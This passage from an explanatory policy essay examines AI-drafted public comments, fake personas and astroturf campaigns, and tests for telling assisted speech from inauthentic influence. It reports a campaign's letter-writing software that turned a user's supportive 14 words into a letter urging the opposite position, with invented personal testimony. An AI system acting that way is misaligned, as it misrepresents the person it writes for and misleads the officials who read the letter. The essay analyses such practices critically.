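Privacy is a weaker objection when the check keeps names from the public. Nader Afzalan, the Berkeley lecturer who suggested asking commenters about their stake in an issue, also proposed validating people before letting them comment anonymously, which might encourage franker answers (Planning Magazine). An agency could email a link, record that the person had confirmed the text, and publish the comment unsigned. But the agency would still hold a list linking names to opinions, which a hacker might steal or a court might order the agency to produce. Kelly Hickler, a planner who co-wrote a guide to online public comment, told the magazine that fear of leaks can discourage people from commenting. Like Afzalan, she suggests asking for a postal code.

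A personhood credential could remove the need for the list. The holder would use it to sign the exact text of a comment, and the agency would learn that one person approved that text and hadn't already commented on the rule. This would combine an account check and a message check. The agency could publish the comment without a name or mark the name as unverified. A doctor who wanted officials to consider her profession could prove it separately.

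Public agencies are far from having such a system. The South Coast district is only considering human verification, and federal agencies won't have to check that commenters are human unless Congress passes Clay Higgins's bill. Even then, their duty to consider every unique comment would make it hard to discard comments from people who couldn't or wouldn't verify that they're human.

An agency could accept every comment, answer every argument, and report the number of verified commenters separately. That count would be harder to inflate than today's totals, but it would leave out people without credentials. Adler and colleagues worry that others might discount what unverified people say, or even label it disinformation. Officials who read the verified comments first might also pay less attention to the rest.

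## Where can the line between assisted speech and inauthentic influence be drawn?

Any authenticity rule has to specify what it checks. Each of the five questions about authenticity can be turned into a test:

- Wording test: the named speaker must choose the words.
- Real-speaker test: the named speaker must be a real person.
- Endorsement test: the named speaker must knowingly approve this particular message.
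- Numbers test: the apparent number of independent supporters must be true.
- Sponsor test: anyone who pays for or organises the message must say so openly.

| Test | A: tenant's own comment | B: 20,000 letters, each approved | C: 20,000 letters, none approved | D: 200 invented personas | E: agent posting daily |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Fails, at least partly | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
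| Real speaker | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Endorsement | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails | Disputed |
| Numbers | Passes | Disputed | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Sponsor | Passes | Passes if the letters name the association | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Verdict most people would probably accept | Allow | Allow if the association is open about its part | Forbid | Forbid | Allow with a label |

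The last row is a judgement, but it matches California's SB 1159 on cases A and D. Cases B and E are much less settled.

### Where each test goes wrong

The wording test gives all five cases the same result, so it can't distinguish the tenant from the firm with 200 personas. The real-speaker test catches the firm but misses case C, because the people on the association's mailing list are real. Federal law has the same gap. *Robotic rulemaking*, a 2023 Brookings essay, points out that the Administrative Procedure Act requires only that a commenter be a "person", regardless of who or what drafted the comment.

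Cases C and D both fail the endorsement test, since an invented person can't approve anything, and the tenant passes. Case B also passes, even though officials may mistake 20,000 prompted letters for 20,000 spontaneous ones. The test has a second gap on sites that allow pen names, where one person can sincerely endorse forty posts from forty pseudonymous accounts, as the single operator behind the Polish network might have done.

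The numbers test would flag that operator, but a strict reading of "independent" would also flag a tenants' union whose 300 members post on the same afternoon. A more practical version would require that one person not appear to be several and that an organised campaign not appear unorganised.

The sponsor test addresses the second part, because once the letters in case B name the association, officials know the letters were coordinated and can interpret the varied wording with that in mind. Disclosure alone would still permit forgery, since an association could name itself on every letter without asking the signers. Endorsement, a limit on multiple identities and an openly named organiser together produce the verdicts in the last row for cases A to D, and none of these requirements depends on who chose the words.

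### Approval without reading

The endorsement test depends on the quality of the approval. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) examines what people approve when they can see the text. In the main study, 1,501 British adults each gave their opinion on three political propositions as a numerical rating, as bullet points and as a full paragraph. One of three AI models then wrote its own version from one of those inputs, and the writers edited it until it reflected their opinion.

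Writers changed the AI paragraph only 23% of the time, and most changes were small. In 63% of cases they preferred it to their own paragraph, and about half of those who did said it reflected their opinion better. But when about 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing who or what had written them, the AI versions made the writers seem 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale and 7.8 points more confident. Most writers had said they didn't want AI to make their politics look more extreme. Warning a new group of writers about such effects didn't lead them to edit more.

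These writers met the endorsement test, and readers still got a slightly wrong idea of them. The shift in extremity is small, the models date from mid-2025, and people with more at stake might edit more carefully. The effect was smaller when the writer supplied more. Across 20 rating scales, readers' impressions moved by an average of 10.5 points when the model had only a numerical rating, and by 4.8 when it rewrote the person's own full paragraph. A tenant who gives the chatbot a rough draft will probably get a more faithful letter than one who types a single sentence.

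Letters written with a campaign's own software can depart much further from what the sender thinks. In August 2026 Rachel Antell, who researches archive footage for documentaries, tried a letter-writing site run by Neighbors for Strong Communities, the group behind the Knoxville camera texts. The group wanted Californians to ask their attorney general, Rob Bonta, to settle his lawsuit against Paramount's takeover of Warner Bros. Discovery. Antell typed 14 words thanking Bonta for trying to block the merger. She recounted in The Contrarian that the site produced a letter in her name that urged him to drop his opposition and included a memory of struggling to find work, which she had never described.

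Antell could review the letter before sending it and noticed the problem, but someone who skimmed it would have sent Bonta the opposite of their opinion, along with false testimony. The group called the letter an error, according to a later article in The Contrarian. One user's experience can't show how often this happened. Tanner Kelly, who co-founded the group and founded the company whose software writes the letters, calls them "AI-assisted".

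A click on "send" is therefore weak evidence of endorsement. A stricter standard would require the person to choose a position before the software writes anything, and the software to then display the whole text. Antell's letter would fail this standard because the software didn't follow the position she had chosen. Nobody can force signers to read their letters, but a company can at least make sure that a letter sent unread supports the position the signer chose.

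### An agent with blanket permission

The person in case E approved a practice without seeing the individual posts, and California's new law doesn't settle whether that is enough. SB 1159, as reproduced by GovBuddy, lets people use "autonomous agents" for their own dealings with government, as long as the volume is ordinary. Yet the law's findings state that public participation presupposes "deliberative judgment", which AI systems lack. Legislators knew how such agents work, since a Senate committee analysis of the bill describes agents that fill in forms and submit text without pausing for human review. An agent that files one unread comment a month seems to be permitted, but it also seems to be what worried the legislature.

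One useful test is how much the owner decided. An owner might approve a text, a position on one proposal ("oppose the rent cap for me"), or only a general outlook ("speak up for tenants"). Suppose a tenant tells an agent to object to anything that raises rents, and the agent objects to a proposed city fire-safety rule that would add $4 a month. The tenant, whose neighbour's flat burned down last year, would have supported the rule. The comment carries a real name and follows the tenant's instructions, but it states a position the tenant doesn't hold.

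Letting an AI agent take a position on one named proposal is close to what a politician does with a speechwriter, although the politician would normally see the speech. If the agent instead works from its owner's general outlook, the arrangement is closer to joining a tenants' union, which will speak on rules its members haven't read. The union misleads nobody because it speaks in its own name. An agent could do the same by posting as "automated comment on behalf of" its owner, which is roughly what X's label for automated accounts achieves.

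Labelling works less well in a docket, where officials may also want to know how many people looked at a rule. An agency could answer any new point an AI agent raises but leave the comment out of its tally of supporters until the agent's owner confirms it. The agency could also notify the owner after each submission and offer a simple way to withdraw the comment. This would catch some mistakes, but an owner who ignores the notice hasn't approved the comment.

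### Prompted and paid supporters

Asking people to write to officials is ordinary politics, and a person who writes after getting a text message may care as much as one who thought of it unaided. But the number of letters means little without the number of people asked. CiviClick contacted about 25 people for every email it produced against the South Coast rules. Those who didn't respond weren't necessarily in favour of the rules, since most people ignore such messages. Even so, officials could judge the strength of opposition better if they knew both figures, and campaigns could easily report how many people they contacted.

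If a sponsor pays $5 for every letter, some senders will hold the opinion anyway and others will sign for the money. The endorsement test can't easily tell them apart, because both have read and approved the text. The Bell employees were a similar case, since they were real reviewers but readers couldn't see that they worked for Bell. An organiser can disclose prompting once for a whole campaign, but each paid supporter's letter should mention the payment, or readers will assume the sender acted out of conviction.

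### When independent drafts converge

A thousand tenants who have never heard of each other may ask chatbots for help and send letters with very similar arguments. Every letter passes the real-speaker, endorsement and sponsor tests.

Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Collapse*, measured how strong this convergence can be. They had five leading AI models answer the questions from 195 *New York Times* debates, in each of which several invited writers had answered the same question. Within a debate, 65.3% of the human writers' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. When asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models recommended keeping basic hygiene and giving up the pursuit of sterility. Two of the nine human writers made that argument, while others wrote about religious purification or cultural differences.

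Asking a model for varied answers helped, but a typical model still found only about half of the distinct human arguments. Pooling all five models recovered 98.1% of the arguments that several people had made, but 67.8% of those that only one person had made. Agencies need the rare arguments most, such as the engineer's correction to the fire-safety table. Even when a model received a writer's main argument, biography and tone, its supporting reasons were less varied than those of human writers.

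The comparison probably exaggerates what an agency would lose. Newspaper editors presumably invite contributors who will disagree in interesting ways, while ordinary tenants would repeat each other more. Mass campaigns were already repetitive before chatbots, and only 6% of the electronic comments on net neutrality were unique. *Argument Collapse* also tests models writing largely by themselves, whereas a tenant can tell a chatbot about the school around the corner. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) suggests that using several assistants with different roles might expose writers to more ideas than using one general assistant.

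A standard formula shows how much information related observations contain:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the average correlation between any two of 1,000 letters is only 0.05, the letters together are about as informative as 20 fully independent ones. Officials who want to know why tenants support a rent cap could therefore learn little more from a thousand letters shaped by the same few models than from twenty independent ones.

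The formula applies only to the reasons. If a thousand tenants each decided to support the cap before opening a chatbot, all thousand still support it, and their similar drafts don't break any sensible authenticity rule.

### Does drafting with AI damage deliberation?

Some writers think that the tests for identity, endorsement and sponsorship miss the main harm, which is that people lose a way of working out what they think. They argue that someone who has to put an objection into words may discover that it is weak, or that their real complaint is a different one, while someone who receives a finished draft only has to find nothing wrong with it.

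Some evidence supports this view. *Reactive Writers* (2026), which examines how writing with AI changes how people engage with ideas, cites experiments in which people who wrote with a biased assistant produced text that reflected its opinions. It also cites a brain-monitoring study that found weaker neural connectivity in people writing with a language model. The low editing rate in the study by Röttger and colleagues is also consistent with this view, although those participants had already written out their own opinions. California's findings about deliberative judgement show that legislators have taken up the concern.

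The argument is a good reason for people to write their own first drafts, and for schools and civic groups to encourage it, but it is a weaker reason for an authenticity rule. The harm is to the writer's thinking, while authenticity rules protect readers from being wrong about who is speaking. Agencies have never required commenters to deliberate, and they accept form letters from people who spent ten seconds on them. A ban on AI drafting would also silence some people who have thought hard about a rule but can't express their views in official English.

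### Sponsor disclosure under lobbying law

Several US states already regulate grassroots lobbying, meaning campaigns that urge the public to contact officials. These laws require organisers to report their spending, and nobody has to judge whether the letters are authentic.

Washington State's law, which voters approved in 1972, is one of the older ones. Under the Washington State Legislature's *Grass roots lobbying campaigns*, a sponsor must disclose the people running the campaign, the firms it hires, what it pays them, and every funding source of $25 or more. Written advertising and other mass communications must carry the sponsor's name, along with the five largest contributors if a communication costs $1,000 or more. The Washington Public Disclosure Commission's *Grassroots Lobbying* gives the current threshold as $1,500 of spending in a month or $3,000 in three months, and lists an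 exemption for notices that an organisation sends to its own members.

During the legislative session, sponsors must register within 24 hours of launching a campaign. According to a 2023 Washington State Legislature bill report, the deadline used to be 30 days after a campaign qualified. By then, a burst of text messages could already have had its effect. Two groups challenged the law, but a federal appeals court dismissed the case in 2013 because neither had spent enough to be covered, State and Federal Communications reported. The ruling left the law in place without deciding whether it was constitutional.

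New York defines grassroots lobbying by the content of a communication, which must refer to certain government actions, take a clear position and include a call to action (Burns, *Grassroots Lobbying in New York*, 2026). Supplying a petition or a ready-made message for people to send counts as a call to action. Burns, a lawyer, warns that well-meaning civic groups can fall under the rules without realising it and face financial penalties. Public relations firms that help write a message but don't deliver it aren't lobbying, although their role still has to appear in reports, according to Greenberg Traurig's *NYS Comprehensive Lobbying Regulations Take Effect* (2018). AI advocacy platforms often both write and deliver letters, so they might not qualify for that exception.

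California's lobbying disclosure rules cover agency decisions as well as legislation. The *Other Payments to Influence Fact Sheet* from the FPPC, the state's political ethics regulator, lists payments for urging other people to contact state officials among those that lobbying reports must include. California already barred lobbyists and lobbying firms from creating a "fictitious appearance" of public support, or sending officials messages in a real person's name without consent, whether or not they used AI. GovBuddy's *AB 1736* (2026) shows that a law signed in July extends the ban to organisations that employ lobbyists, and a violation is a misdemeanour. An association that hires a lobbyist and then commits the fraud in case C would break this law whether it used a template or a chatbot, whereas SB 1159 applies only if it used a chatbot.

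These laws leave large gaps. Washington's law covers state legislation. California's ban concerns messages to state officials, so it may not protect a regional body such as the South Coast air district. Antell's letter asked an attorney general to drop a lawsuit, which is neither a bill nor a regulation. Kelly had registered as a California lobbyist, but he declined to tell her who was paying for the campaign. Techdirt's *Fake Consumer Group Using AI To Generate Fake Support For Paramount Merger* (2026) reported that the group denies Paramount funds it directly. According to *Three Legal Considerations for Grassroots Grasstops and Public Affairs Campaigns*, the federal Lobbying Disclosure Act doesn't regulate grassroots lobbying. A campaign that fills a federal docket therefore has no general duty under that act to reveal its sponsor.

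Even where disclosure works, it may not reach the official being lobbied. The sponsor's name appears in the text message to the resident and in a state filing, but the official receives a letter signed only by the resident. Legislators could fix this by requiring campaign software to attach the sponsor's registration number to every letter it delivers. The rules would need a reasonable threshold that exempts small groups, because someone like Margaret McIntyre, who handed out unsigned leaflets about a school tax, shouldn't have to file monthly reports.

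### Genuine comments dismissed as AI-made

Officials and campaigners can also abuse suspicion of AI. Brookings warned in 2023 that if agencies couldn't tell valid comments from malicious ones, they might assume that any comment could be fake and discount them all. The law doesn't allow an agency to ignore every comment, but an official can read them less carefully without breaking it.

The South Coast case shows how easily a whole group of people can come under suspicion. In the Assembly privacy committee's analysis of SB 1159, the bill's author refers to at least 20,000 comments "generated by AI", although nobody has established that. In the opinion article *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments*, Mary Nichols, a former chair of California's state air regulator, blames a "flood of fake comments" for the defeat of the rules. She has good reason to want an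 investigation. But if thousands of residents did send those emails because they feared the cost of a new heater, her description dismisses their comments as fake too.

Opponents of SB 1159 feared that agencies would dismiss real people in this way, but their letters quoted in the committee's analysis cite no actual case. The risk depends a good deal on the agency's test. Under a wording test, an accused commenter has to prove that no chatbot was involved, which is nearly impossible, and a detector's mistake can look like evidence. Under an endorsement test, the named person only has to confirm that they approved the comment, which takes a one-line reply. Using a chatbot wouldn't break the rules, so accusing someone of it would achieve little.

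An agency would still need limits on how it asks commenters for confirmation, because an official could otherwise demand it only from critics. The agency could send the same question to a random sample of commenters on every side, treat a missing reply as inconclusive, and answer the arguments in a comment whatever the commenter replies.

### Who could hold the evidence

| Test | Evidence needed | Who could hold it |
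|---|---|---|
| Wording | Prompts, drafting history or a watermark | AI company, or the writer |
| Real speaker | An identity check or proof of personhood | Platform, agency or an outside issuer |
| Endorsement | A record that the named person saw and approved the text | Advocacy vendor, or an agency that sends confirmation links |
| Numbers | Links between accounts, and records of bulk uploads | Platform or agency |
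| Sponsor | Contracts and payments | Sponsor and vendor, or a regulator if they file reports |

Agencies already hold some of this evidence. In 2023 the federal comment website required a key that the government could revoke for automated submissions and capped them at 500 an hour, according to Brookings. At that rate, one key would need almost two years to submit the 8.5 million false comments from the broadband campaign, but only 40 hours to submit 20,000 letters. The key identifies the uploader but does not show whether the signers agreed.

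The advocacy vendor is best placed to show endorsement, because its software can record what each supporter typed, which draft they saw, what they changed and when they approved it. But the sponsor pays the vendor, and the lead generators in 2017 reported consent that nobody had given. An agency could accept bulk letters only from vendors that keep such records, then check a random sample with the people named. A record showing Antell's 14 words beside the draft of her letter would have exposed the problem at once.

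AI companies can see things that nobody else can, such as an instruction to make every letter support a merger whatever the user types. OpenAI has used similar access to find covert operations. But giving officials routine access to prompts would let them read what citizens told a chatbot before deciding what to say in public, including the reasons they left out. For most comments, a vendor's approval record and the named person's answer would be enough without the prompts.
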